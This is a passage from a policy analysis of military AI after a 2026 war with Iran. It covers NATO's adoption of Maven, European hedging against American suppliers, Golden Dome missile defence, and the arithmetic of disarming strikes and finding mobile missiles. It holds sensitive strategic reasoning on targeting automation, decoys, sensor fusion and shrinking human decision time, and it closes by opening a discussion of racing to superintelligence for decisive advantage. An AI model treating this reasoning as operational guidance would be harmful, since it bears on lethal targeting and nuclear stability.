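On 3 April the Tasnim News Agency, which has ties to the Iranian state, published a very different reading of the war. It conceded that AI had given the United States and Israel clear tactical superiority, but argued that they had failed to turn this into strategic success because AI has basic limits in politics and strategy, according to Shafaq News' *US-Israeli AI advantage has not translated into strategic victory against Iran* (2026). Tasnim had an obvious reason to say that the enemy was failing, just as PLA Daily had a reason to promote modernisation. The two readings are compatible, since PLA Daily's concerns how to fight and Tasnim's concerns what fighting can achieve.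 Recorded Future still expects Iran to put more AI into hacking and propaganda and to benefit from Russia's work on AI-guided drones.

The war also boosted adoption of military AI in the United States. On 9 March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget, citing the need to keep a "decision advantage". The Pentagon then asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system. The order came nine days after the strike on Minab, long before investigators had worked out what part Maven had played in it. But Maven was already growing quickly, and Palantir says the number of users had doubled every six months for more than two years.

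### How a display can deter a rival and speed up its adoption

A show of strength could frighten a rival and also make it stronger, because the display affects both whether the rival fights now and what it buys for later.

Suppose Beland will attack Aland only if it thinks its chance of winning is at least 30 percent. It believes that its present forces have a 35 percent chance against Aland's AI, and that adopting AI of its own would raise this to 40 percent. Then Aland wins an impressive air campaign elsewhere. Beland now puts its chance at only 20 percent with its present forces, but still at 40 percent with AI. The campaign has deterred Beland from attacking this year. But adopting AI would now add 20 percentage points instead of 5, so Beland has four times as much to gain from it. Once Beland adopts AI, its chance is above 30 percent again and it is no longer deterred, unless Aland has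 improved as well.

The war was more persuasive than the parade in Beijing because everybody could see that the strikes on Iran worked, whereas analysts could not tell whether the drones on display did. Rivals also learned from the war that a platform like Maven can run a large campaign, which makes it less risky to build one, and they learned from Minab where such a system can go wrong. They could look for weak points too. PLA Daily recommended "anti-AI" methods to disrupt an opponent's automated targeting, which would cost less than matching every American system.

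The Chinese military was responding mainly to what American forces did in a war, as it had after the 1991 Gulf War. The doctrine influenced the Chinese response less directly, by encouraging the United States to build such forces and to seek an overwhelming opening attack.

The war also used up some of the weapons the United States relies on to deter attacks. Scharre expects the United States to need years to replace the interceptors it fired, and until then its forces in Asia and Europe will be more exposed too. Chinese planners could reasonably conclude from the war that American targeting is formidable and that American missile defences will be short of interceptors for some time.

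## American allies: keeping pace with the United States and reducing dependence on it

The war with Iran left the United States short of interceptors, and President Trump threatened during the war to stop supplying weapons to Ukraine unless European allies helped reopen the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Grenada Chronicle (2026). Allies had to wonder both whether the United States would defend them and whether it would pull them into a war they had not chosen.

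### Abandonment and entrapment

Political scientists call these two fears abandonment and entrapment, and it is hard for an ally to reduce both at once. Sending ships to Hormuz gives it a better claim to American help later but brings it into the war, while staying out gives Washington a reason to question the alliance's purpose.

A protector that adopts AI quickly makes both fears worse. Slower allies become less useful to it, so it may decide that it can fight without them. If they buy its software to keep up, they come to depend on something it could withdraw. Faster planning also gives allies less time to object. Suppose an allied government needs six hours to consult its ministers before it lets American aircraft use its bases. The ministers have time to refuse if planning a strike takes 24 hours, but if software cuts the planning to two hours, the strike may begin before they decide.

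Europe has reasons unrelated to AI to fear abandonment by the United States. The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure* lists Trump's threats to leave NATO and annex Greenland, and the troop withdrawals his government has announced. Europe still relies heavily on the United States for early-warning satellites, refuelling aircraft, heavy transport and nuclear deterrence.

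### Fighting at the same speed

Forces are interoperable when they can work together, which now mostly means sharing data. If one country's radar detects a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour and a neighbour's gunners get the message five minutes later, the drone will have flown 15 kilometres and the message will be of little use.

Linking each pair of NATO's 32 members separately would take 496 connections. Because that is impractical, NATO has traditionally relied on common technical standards, which take years to agree on. A shared platform like Maven needs only one connection per country. NATO is also trying out AI that translates between national command systems, which could reduce the need for standards, according to Shephard Media's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement*.

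The technology is probably the easier part of using AI in a coalition. CSET's *Coalition Operations* (2026) found that AI could help allies build a shared picture of the battlefield, choose targets together, translate, and decide what they may disclose to one another. The main obstacles it found were political or bureaucratic. Countries classify the same information differently, and staff have tracked national restrictions in "enormous spreadsheets". Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on military change, said in November that the alliance already had the technology but could not share classified data on a large scale (Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*).

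When an AI model summarizes reports from ten countries, it is also unclear who may decide to release the summary. In *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*, Wentling (2026) quotes a NATO official's warning that more intelligence is useless unless it reaches the right person in time.

### The 2025 adoption plan

On 25 June 2025 NATO's leaders endorsed the *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) to speed up the use of new technology. Under the plan, members should generally take no more than 24 months from identifying a need to acquiring a new product and integrating it into their forces, though immature technologies may take longer. The plan allows three months for market research and 12 for testing and integration, which leaves about nine for contracts and everything else. Members do nearly all of the buying themselves, so NATO can recommend these deadlines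 but not enforce them.

The leaders called their technological edge "an essential enabler of our military dominance" and said they intended to win a "technology adoption race". Governments that seldom talk about dominance at home thus endorsed it as an aim for the alliance, without defining it.

They also agreed to accept more risk, but only "some acquisition and procedural risks", such as spending money on a product that fails. That is much narrower than Hegseth's instruction to accept imperfectly aligned AI. The plan ties adoption to international law and NATO's principles for responsible use. A NATO official told the UK Defence Journal that shorter timelines did not mean giving soldiers risky technology. He thought 24 months was realistic and sometimes too slow, since forces could acquire ordinary commercial products in six to nine months.

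### Maven from purchase to use

NATO's best example of fast adoption predates the plan. On 25 March 2025, it bought a version of the Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its military operations, six months after outlining what it needed (NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025)). It held no competition for the contract. A spokesperson told Janes, a defence publication, that nine member countries were already using Maven.

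The system reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026, and NATO's security board cleared it for all work on the classified network, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). That was about 21 months after NATO outlined the requirement, so the system met the later plan's deadline. Full security approval took a year, whereas CSET reports it can take 18 months on American networks.

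This was an easy case, though, because NATO was buying for its own headquarters, considered only one supplier, and chose a product that American forces had used for years. A defence ministry that has to compare suppliers and persuade a parliament may find it much harder to finish within 24 months.

NATO also has to get its officers to use the technology. Its version of Maven has more than 10,000 users, according to AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. The American version had over 20,000 in May 2025 and would have reached about 80,000 a year later if it grew as fast as Palantir says. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer in charge of NATO's Maven team, said in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* on 30 November that the generals and admirals understood the need for AI, but that some officers of his own rank resisted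 it and would rather "stick with the PowerPoint".

### The July 2026 package

In July 2026 NATO's leaders met in Ankara and turned to a different problem, that small companies with good products often have no factory. To help such companies, NATO's Innovation Scale-Up Package included a published list of what NATO's forces need, so that companies know what to develop. NATO also called on banks, pension funds and other investors to put a significantly larger share of their money into these companies over the next three years, and it set up the NATO Engine, a register that matches companies with factories that have spare capacity. Its pilot covers 3D printing, engineering services and contract manufacturing.

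The package contains few firm promises. Members will "aim to" adopt more new products and "consider" sharing technology, and NATO takes no part in the deals that companies make through the Engine.

By late 2026 there were some results, most of them small. NATO says it has completed a first round of Task Force X, which tries out uncrewed systems alongside ordinary forces in the Baltic. On 5 November NATO (2026) opened an online marketplace for defences against drones. It offers 16 products from five companies, and members can buy them without a further tender, according to Shephard Media's *Can NATO’s CUAS marketplace turn urgent demand into deliveries?*. NATO DIANA, the alliance's accelerator for new companies, is paying ten firms €100,000 each, or €1 million in total, to demonstrate software for "decision superiority", the Joint Chiefs' phrase from 2000.

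More than 30 countries and 100 companies took part in a larger trial in Latvia in October. They tested whether national sensors and command systems could work together against drones, and whether AI could more than halve the time between receiving information and deciding on a target. IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting* notes that NATO was gathering evidence there, not buying anything. The chair of NATO's Military Committee hopes to have a working multinational defence against drone swarms on the eastern flank next year (The Brussels Times' *NATO eyes rapid tech integration as testing in Latvia targets drone threats*).

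NATO's own officials are not satisfied with the pace. One said in June that the alliance was embracing AI "faster than many assume, but not yet fast enough", according to AFCEA's *NATO Prioritizes Rapid Procurement, Industry Collaboration* (2026). In late October, Secretary General Mark Rutte was still urging members to "turn commitments into contracts", according to The Brussels Times' *NATO calls for urgent defence production boost to meet rising threats* (2026).

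### Responding to Russia or to Washington?

NATO officials explain the hurry mostly by pointing to Russia. Before the 2025 summit, Assistant Secretary General Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe said that Russia had cut its product development cycle to between two and 12 weeks during the war in Ukraine (Davies, *NATO summit*). Twenty-four months is about nine to 52 times as long. Ellermann-Kingombe also mentioned the close ties between China's industry and its armed forces.

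NATO's 2026 list of what it wants to buy supports this explanation. It covers large land formations, defence against aircraft and missiles, long-range strikes, medical evacuation and logistics, all of which a land war in Europe would require. A NATO general said the work on drone defences became more urgent after drones entered Polish airspace. At Ankara the allies also promised Ukraine €70 billion in support for 2026 and the same amount for 2027, according to *Assessing Ankara* (Gisclon, 2026).

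Officials may prefer to cite Russia because admitting to pressure from Washington is awkward. But American influence is easier to see in how NATO adopts AI than in its decision to adopt it. Maven is an American product, the two officers leading NATO's Maven team are American, and Task Force X resembles two US Navy task forces. NATO would probably have moved much more slowly if Russia had not invaded Ukraine. Even if the Pentagon had never spoken of dominance, the alliance would still have wanted software compatible with its strongest member's, although it might have felt less pressure to get it soon.

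American unreliability also pushes allies to adopt military AI. A European government that doubts the United States would help defend it needs more forces of its own, and AI is one way to get more from a small force. The same doubt makes it less willing to buy that AI from Americans.

### The fear of a kill switch

On 12 June 2026 the United States barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most powerful models, because they were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had to shut both models down immediately, and even its foreign employees lost access, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI takes centre stage at G7*. European officials had long worried that American technology might contain a "kill switch". The United States lifted the ban after 18 days, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*.

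The ban was not aimed at NATO's forces, and it does not prove that Washington could turn off NATO's Maven. The system runs on NATO's own servers and can use other models, including those of the French company Mistral. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's European business, says that neither Palantir nor the American government can enter a customer's system and disable it (TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*). He may well be right, but a supplier or its government can still do harm by withholding updates, because software goes out of date, especially in a war.

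A more worrying case came from Ukraine, which uses Starshield, a military satellite service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Starshield terminals stopped working on fast-moving vehicles and aircraft, making it harder to use drones that intercept Russian attacks. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, because Trump had demanded that Ukraine stop striking Russian refineries. American officials, Ukrainian officials and Musk gave different accounts of what happened.

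### Germany's hedge

Germany is hedging by staying close to the United States while building the means to manage without it. In April 2026 Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, the head of the German military's cyber command, ruled out buying from Palantir for the time being. He said it was "simply inconceivable" to give a company's staff access to the national database, according to Reuters' *Germany’s military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt* (2026). Koschyk and Joslyn (2026) report in *Europe's answer to Palantir?* that others object because customers cannot see how the software reaches its results.

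Palantir has a fair answer to Daum. Mosley says that customers decide whether Palantir staff take part, that any who did would be security-cleared citizens of the customer's country, and that Maven can run without them. Palantir's answer is weaker on the broader objection, which concerns the American government more than the company.

Daum's command is assessing 30 AI tools, most of them German, and plans a prototype for the second quarter of 2027 and full use in 2028 (The Next Web's *Germany is evaluating 30 AI tools for its military*). The tools come from many companies, so Germany will have to make them work together, which is what Maven already does.

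Germany has gone further with software for combat drones. Hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026) reports that on 4 November the Munich company Helsing gave the procurement office the source code of a system that connects uncrewed combat aircraft, sensors and other equipment. The state owns the code and can change it without asking Helsing. This protects Germany better than merely buying from a European company, which could also raise its prices or go bankrupt.

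Reports give different sums for the contract. In June, *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (Stan, 2026) described a planned deal worth €580 million. *Helsing gegen Palantir* (news.at, 2026) reports that the procurement office puts the programme at more than €220 million, for two experimental aircraft and two ground stations. The two sums may cover different parts of the work.

A week later Helsing presented Clarity, a direct competitor to Maven, without naming any customers. Palantir replied that Europe might be unprepared for current threats if debates about sovereignty delayed proven technology (dpa-AFX's *Helsing fordert US-Rivale mit militärischer KI-Plattform heraus* (2026)).

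Delay is the main argument against hedging. Suppose an American system is worth 10 a year from the start, and a domestic one is worth 8 a year but arrives two years later. Over ten years, the American system is worth 100 and the domestic one 64. If the United States cuts off the American system after two years with probability p, its expected value falls to 100 − 80p, and the domestic system is better only if p is above 45 percent, which is a high threshold. But a cut-off would be most likely in a crisis, when the system is worth far more than in a normal year, and this lowers the threshold considerably.

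German officers can use Maven at NATO's headquarters while Germany's own forces wait for German software. Ruprecht von Butler, the German general who commands the NATO centre that tested Maven in this year's exercises, has praised the system.

### France's hedge

France already had a leading AI company, Mistral, to buy from. On 16 December 2025 the armed forces ministry notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* (2026). The agreement lets the forces and related bodies, such as the Atomic Energy Commission, use Mistral's models and services on French infrastructure (Marchandon, 2026, *France’s armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*). AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, runs the agreement and is also trying to build a combat unit of autonomous robots,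 according to RSIS (2026).

In June 2026 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces declared defence AI an essential security interest, citing the need to be ready for a major war by 2030 (*Intelligence artificielle*, 2026). EU law lets governments depart from open tendering to protect such interests, so the declaration may also help French companies win contracts.

French intelligence found it harder to leave Palantir. The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* recounts that the domestic service, the DGSI, renewed its contract and announced only six months later that it would switch to ChapsVision, a French company. France and Germany have since promised to examine a joint alternative to Maven, starting from Arcadia, a French command system. German officials later worried that a French-led project would just replace one dependency with another. If every ally reasons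 like this, Europe could end up with several incompatible systems, and its forces would then find it easiest to share data through the American one.

European defence technology companies still depend partly on American investors, who supplied more than a third of the nearly $9 billion invested in them in 2025, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026). Helsing's newest backers include Goldman Sachs and JPMorganChase, though the company says it is still mostly European-owned. This is a much weaker form of dependence than renting an American model, because an American shareholder can't switch off software whose code the German state holds.

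### Japan without a NATO

Japan also depends on American protection, but its treaty is with the United States alone. No alliance headquarters can buy a system for Japan and its neighbours, and Japan has to arrange data sharing with Australia or South Korea separately. CSET's *In applying AI to military decision-making, the IP4 should learn from NATO* (2026) recommends that Japan, Australia, South Korea and New Zealand draw on NATO's experience. Some of that experience will be hard to copy, because NATO adopted Maven quickly partly by making a single purchase for a shared headquarters.

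Japan's largest effort of this kind is SHIELD, a plan to defend its coasts with large numbers of aerial, surface and underwater drones. The government set aside about ¥100 billion for it in the 2026 budget. The obvious reasons are China's growing forces near Japan's south-western islands and a shortage of young recruits. Both would remain if the United States gave up its doctrine of dominance, so a nearby rival explains the hurry better than the American posture does, as in Europe.

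Japan has fewer ways to reduce its dependence on the United States because it has no group of neighbours with which to share the cost of a common system, as France and Germany can in principle do in Europe. But it is developing a fighter with Britain and Italy, which suggests that it also values having partners other than the United States.

### Different rules on one system

Allies differ in what they allow their forces to do with AI. Japan's government has said it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, whereas the Pentagon's policy permits them with "appropriate levels" of human judgement. Most NATO members are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges them to check that each new weapon is lawful. The United States never ratified it, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy. European forces may also have to answer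 to the European Court of Human Rights for some of what they do abroad. When the Pentagon requires suppliers to permit "any lawful use", it means lawful under American law, and an ally's law may be stricter.

The gap is narrower in daily use. NATO is testing a targeting system and says people will keep authority over decisions to attack. Helsing says an operator selects every target in Clarity. According to the company, the software proposes a target only when several independent sources agree, and it records who made each decision. A person also selects the target in Maven. The rules may diverge more once there are too many drones for people to approve every strike.

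Shared software can enforce some national rules better than people can. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the AI chief of NATO's Maven team, told AFCEA that if a country marks an image "not for targeting", a tag can keep it out of the targeting screens, "so you can't even make the mistake anymore". An officer with a spreadsheet of restrictions could easily overlook one.

A tag protects an image more reliably than what someone has learned from it. An analyst who has seen a launcher in a restricted image knows where to look in an unrestricted one. A language model's summary might also mention the launcher, and somebody else might later use that summary to pick targets. To prevent this, the restriction would have to carry over to everything the model writes.

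A harder problem arises when allies have different rules about what they may strike. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets, and one ally's rules forbid striking 30 of them. A system that matches targets with available units can assign those 30 to a country with looser rules. The first ally has obeyed its own law, but its radar may have found some of the targets, and its tankers may refuel the aircraft that hit them. If one of the targets turns out to be a school, as in Minab, that ally's government will have to explain its part in the strike. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* says that the Pentagon lacks adequate safeguards for such software and that this endangers allied forces, among others.

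An ally can avoid this by withholding its data or leaving the system during an operation it opposes. But its partners then lose access to its sensors, and it may lose access to theirs when a nearby war makes that access most valuable.

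## Missile defence, AI surveillance and the fear of a disarming strike

Russia and China rely on their nuclear weapons to deter the United States. This works only if enough of the weapons would survive an American attack and reach their targets. AI may make the weapons easier to find, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a programme, now called Golden Dome, to shoot down missiles fired at the United States. Russia and China have more to fear from AI surveillance and missile defence together than from either alone.

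### The arithmetic of retaliation

Nuclear powers protect their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a first strike, by keeping missiles in hardened silos, on mobile launchers and on submarines. A disarming strike aims to destroy these weapons before their owner can fire them. It does not have to destroy them all if the attacker's missile defences can stop the rest.

Suppose Beland has 100 launchers with one warhead each. Aland's first strike destroys a share f of the launchers, and its defences stop a share i of the warheads Beland fires back, so 100(1 − f)(1 − i) warheads arrive. With f = 0.5 and i = 0.2, that is 40. If better defences raise i to 0.5, the number falls to 25. If better surveillance raises f to 0.9 instead, it falls to 8. With both improvements, only 5 arrive, and Beland would need 800 launchers for 40 to arrive again.

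However, real defences can engage only a limited number of missiles, which can make a small defence more threatening than the formula suggests. Suppose Aland can stop at most ten missiles. If Beland attacked first with all 100, 90 would get through. But if Aland struck first and destroyed 90 launchers, it could stop all ten remaining missiles. Russia can therefore fear a defence that could never stop its whole arsenal.

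Aland would probably not attack on these numbers, because even five warheads could destroy five cities, and it is hard to think of a gain worth that risk. But Beland doesn't know f or i, and Aland's generals may overestimate both. An attacker needs to be almost certain of success before it strikes, while the other side starts to worry at a much lower probability. Fear of a disarming strike can therefore drive a build-up even if nobody would ever attempt such a strike.

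### What Trump ordered

After 2002, American policy was to defend the homeland only against "rogue" states, such as North Korea, and against accidental or unauthorised launches. Trump's order *The Iron Dome for America* (Federal Register, 2025) extended the aim to any foreign aerial attack, including one by a "peer" adversary. It calls for satellites that can hit missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight while the engines burn, and for more interceptors to protect cities.

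In the order, Trump also asked for ways to defeat missile attacks "prior to launch" and for a "custody layer" of satellites to track moving targets. Defense One (2025) described Pentagon slides that also list "integrated left-right of launch" as a feature, meaning that the system would draw on intelligence from long before a missile takes off. In the illustration, interceptors raise i, while finding and destroying missiles on the ground raises f. Trump also promised to "guarantee" America's second-strike capability, and Russian and Chinese planners want the same for their countries.

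The first stage is much narrower. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that this stage would prioritise defence against attacks by rogue states and "coercive decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). The Pentagon plans to finish it by 2028, mostly by connecting systems it already has. A second stage, with newer technology such as directed-energy weapons, is due by 2035.

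### AI in the command system

American interceptor systems such as Patriot and THAAD have their own radars, and Guetlein wants them to work as one nationwide system. Software would have to combine data from military, commercial and some allied sensors, identify each object, choose the best weapon for it, guide the shot and check whether it hit. Guetlein said in August that this needs "a bunch of artificial intelligence", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. Operators could set the level of automation anywhere from none to full, and he expects them to raise it as a fight speeds up.

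A missile's boost phase lasts three to five minutes. If sensors take 45 seconds to confirm a launch and an interceptor takes two minutes to reach the missile, a three-minute boost phase leaves 15 seconds to choose an interceptor and approve the shot, and there may be hundreds of missiles.

Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but object that Guetlein has described a dial without saying who may turn it. They also ask what the system should do about an object that could be a missile or debris. They want officials to write the rules in advance and rehearse them, as Israel has done for its air-raid warnings, which a radar detection can trigger within seconds without anyone's approval. A false siren only sends people to shelters unnecessarily, but a false interception could destroy a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite, which Beijing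 might take as the start of a war if it happened during a crisis.

The first large tests of Golden Dome checked the command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The programme's deputy director says the command system passed "with flying colors", but few details are public.

### Cost and progress

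Guetlein put the cost at about $185 billion through 2035 in written testimony to the Senate, *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two estimates cover different periods and probably different systems. The Pentagon refused to brief the CBO on its plans, according to the Arms Control Association.

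According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, more than 60 percent of the CBO's total is for 7,800 satellites carrying interceptors, which together could engage only ten missiles at once. Satellites in low orbit can't stay over one place, so thousands must circle the Earth to keep about 20 within reach of a launch site, or two for each missile. The satellites average $22 million each, which comes to about $17 billion for every missile they can engage at once, and each lasts only about five years. If an opponent can add a missile and launcher for $100 million, it spends less than a hundredth as much. By Jervis's spending test, preserving the ability to retaliate is far cheaper than blocking it with interceptors in space.

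The CBO also thinks that Russia or China could overwhelm such a system with its current forces. That should reassure both countries about interceptors alone, but less about interceptors combined with a first strike.

Congress provided nearly $25 billion for Golden Dome in 2025, and by November 2026 the programme had committed all of it, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Twelve companies have passed the first of four tests for space-based interceptors. Flight tests begin only in 2027, and Guetlein says he will decide on production after the fourth test, if the interceptors prove affordable.

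Funding for 2027 is uncertain. The Pentagon asked for $398 million in the regular budget and $17.1 billion through reconciliation. It also sought most of its drone money through reconciliation, but Congress never used that process for either request. A Senate committee has proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget and wants an independent cost estimate. In August, Guetlein warned that the funding dispute was putting the programme at risk.

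### Protests from Moscow and Beijing

On 8 May 2025 Russia and China called the Golden Dome programme "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in English. They accused the United States of rejecting the "inseparable interrelationship" between offensive and defensive arms, and objected to the development of ways to destroy missiles before launch. *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025) reports that they also accused Washington of deliberately acquiring a first-strike capability, which would create major obstacles to arms control.

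After a summit in May 2026, they described Golden Dome as "a clear threat to strategic stability", as reported by Wang, in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses 'clear threat' to stability*. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald adds that they called Washington irresponsible for not working on a replacement for a landmark nuclear treaty. (The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired that February.)

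When Russia and China protested against Golden Dome in 2025, it was little more than a plan, so they were clearly reacting to the American posture. But protesting is easy, and Russia has long kept interceptors of its own around Moscow, so the weapons the two countries build are better evidence of how threatened they feel. Guetlein testified that China is on track to double its missile systems and is building hundreds of new intercontinental missiles. That expansion began years before Golden Dome, so the programme cannot have caused it, though earlier American forces may have.

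### Can AI find hidden missiles?

Anyone with satellite pictures can locate a silo, so f depends mainly on whether an attacker can find mobile weapons. Suppose Beland's 100 missile trucks drive among 50,000 other large trucks, and Aland's image-recognition software classifies each one correctly 99 percent of the time. The software finds 99 of the missile trucks but also flags 500 ordinary ones, so only one flagged truck in six is real. If Aland adds a second sensor, such as radar, that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the first's, and counts only the trucks that both flag, it finds about 98 missile trucks with only five false alarms. This ability to combine sensors is the best argument that AI threatens mobile missiles, because no staff of analysts could compare so many images from several sensors in time.

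But the second sensor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and a good decoy fools both. Suppose Beland builds 400 dummy trucks with the right shape, heat and radar reflection. If Aland can't distinguish them from the real ones and has weapons for 100 targets, it will destroy about 20 launchers. If its software learns to recognise three-quarters of the dummies, it will destroy about 50. Beland can also photograph its own dummies from space and improve them, while Aland can't be sure which targets are real until it has attacked.

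A truck-mounted launcher can also move while a missile is on its way. At 40 kilometres an hour, it can be 20 kilometres away after half an hour, so the attacker must keep it in view until the strike. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without a confirmed kill. Software has improved greatly since then, but Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles in 2026 while American forces were using Maven against it. Launchers were only some of the targets in that campaign, but a disarming strike would have to succeed in about an hour.

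Submarines are even harder to find. Light and radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so searchers rely mostly on sound. AI might pick out a faint engine noise that people miss, and the PLA has asked for software to do this. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that AI can try thousands of ideas very cheaply. They list finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles among the problems it might solve.

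The argument is strongest when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics. But a new way of finding submarines needs tests at sea, and a navy probably has few recordings of a rival's quietest submarines. Even a navy that found three of the four submarines on patrol would still face the missiles on the fourth.

But Generous and colleagues point out that a country that made such a breakthrough would try to keep it secret, so the lack of any public sign is only weak evidence that no country has made one. The first of America's new Columbia-class submarines is due in 2031 and the class should serve until late in the century, so its designers had to guess how well anyone could search the sea in the 2080s.

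On present evidence, AI will probably help an attacker find more of an opponent's hidden nuclear weapons, but a disarming strike requires finding nearly all of them at once.

### How a country can restore its ability to retaliate

If Beland fears the worst case in the illustration, with f = 0.9 and i = 0.5, it has several options.

| Response | Effect | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | f = 0.9, i = 0.5 | 5 |
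| Build 700 more launchers | Same shares, larger force | 40 |
| Hide the launchers better | f falls to 0.2 | 40 |
| Use delivery systems that no defence can stop | i falls to 0 | 10 |
| Launch before the attack lands | f falls to 0 | 50 |

New delivery systems help less than one might expect, because most of them would be destroyed on the ground along with the rest of the arsenal. Hiding is the safest choice because dummy trucks don't threaten anyone. In the example above, 400 dummies are as effective as 700 extra launchers.

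Launching early requires no new launchers, but it is the most dangerous option because leaders would have to trust their warning sensors. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide whether the warning was real, and he judged it a false alarm.

Fear of a disarming strike also increases the demand for automation. Software that assesses a warning in one minute instead of five gives leaders four more minutes to think. But a government that expects the first strike to kill its leaders may also want a way to retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if contact with headquarters was lost. China and the United States say that people should control nuclear use, but a person who has two minutes to respond to a warning that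 appears certain has little control.

Generous and colleagues suggest keeping many different kinds of weapon ready, so that no single discovery could disable them all. They concede that this might lead to "a destabilizing arms race".

### The precedent of 2002

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty to stay almost undefended against each other's long-range missiles, so that neither would have to keep adding missiles to be sure it could retaliate. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty in June 2002, citing the danger from rogue states and terrorists. Russia later developed the Avangard, a very fast, manoeuvrable glide vehicle, and the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. In March 2018 President Putin presented these weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal.

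Their design supports his claim, since manoeuvring and extreme range are most useful for getting round defences. The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia also renounced START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

But START II had never come into force, and Soviet engineers had started work on glide vehicles in the 1980s, while the ABM Treaty was still in force, although President Reagan was already promising a missile shield. Kashin dates Moscow's serious worries about war with the West to 1999, three years before the United States withdrew from the treaty. Putin also made his speech less than three weeks before a presidential election. Russia did not respond by deploying more warheads, either. In 2010 it agreed to a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, far fewer than it had in 2002, even though the United States had a few dozen interceptors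 by then.

The withdrawal probably did not start these projects, but it gave Russia a stronger reason to pay for them. Russia had to replace its ageing missiles anyway, but without American defences it would have had little reason to choose such exotic ones. American strength seems to have shaped the PLA's purchases in much the same way.

The cycle has continued since. In his Senate testimony, Guetlein named the Avangard and the Burevestnik among the threats that make Golden Dome necessary.

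### Do defences make nuclear war less likely?

Guetlein argues that Golden Dome will deter attacks by making enemies doubt that they could succeed, and that it will "expand decision space" if deterrence fails. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, likewise rejects the view that missile defence is provocative.

The case for missile defence is most convincing for small attacks, which the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* also cites as a reason for building Golden Dome. Suppose Russia threatens to fire two missiles to make Washington back down in a crisis, assuming that Washington would not answer with hundreds. If American defences could stop ten, that threat would lose most of its value. Russia would have to threaten a dozen or more, and an attack that large would be much more likely to bring full retaliation.

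Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, reach the opposite conclusion about interceptors in space. They expect an "expensive yet brittle" defence that Russia and China could easily get round, and that would encourage destabilising responses. Even a defence that a full arsenal could beat could provoke rivals, because it might still stop the missiles they had left after a first strike. Missiles also take years to build, so rivals must prepare for what the defence could become. Secrecy makes this worse. The Pentagon guarded its plans closely until September 2026, and Russian and Chinese planners have more reason than the CBO to assume the worst about them.

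How much a missile defence threatens Russia also depends on what it protects. Interceptors that shield American leaders and missile silos preserve America's ability to retaliate without weakening Russia's, whereas interceptors that shield cities reduce the damage Russia could do in retaliation. Guetlein's first stage emphasises defence against a decapitation strike, so it should worry Moscow less than Trump's original order. Space-based interceptors blur this distinction because they would hit a missile in its first few minutes of flight, before anyone could be sure whether it was heading for a silo or a city.

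## Racing to superintelligence and threatening to stop the leader

Russia and China worry that AI will help the United States find their missiles on the ground and shoot down any that are launched. Some strategists expect superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to do that and much more. In their view, the first state to control it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. That dominance would be more complete than what the Joint Chiefs of Staff imagined in 2000, and the prospect of it is probably the best reason anyone has offered for hurrying. The same prospect would give every other state a reason to stop the leader, perhaps by force.

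### The case for getting there first

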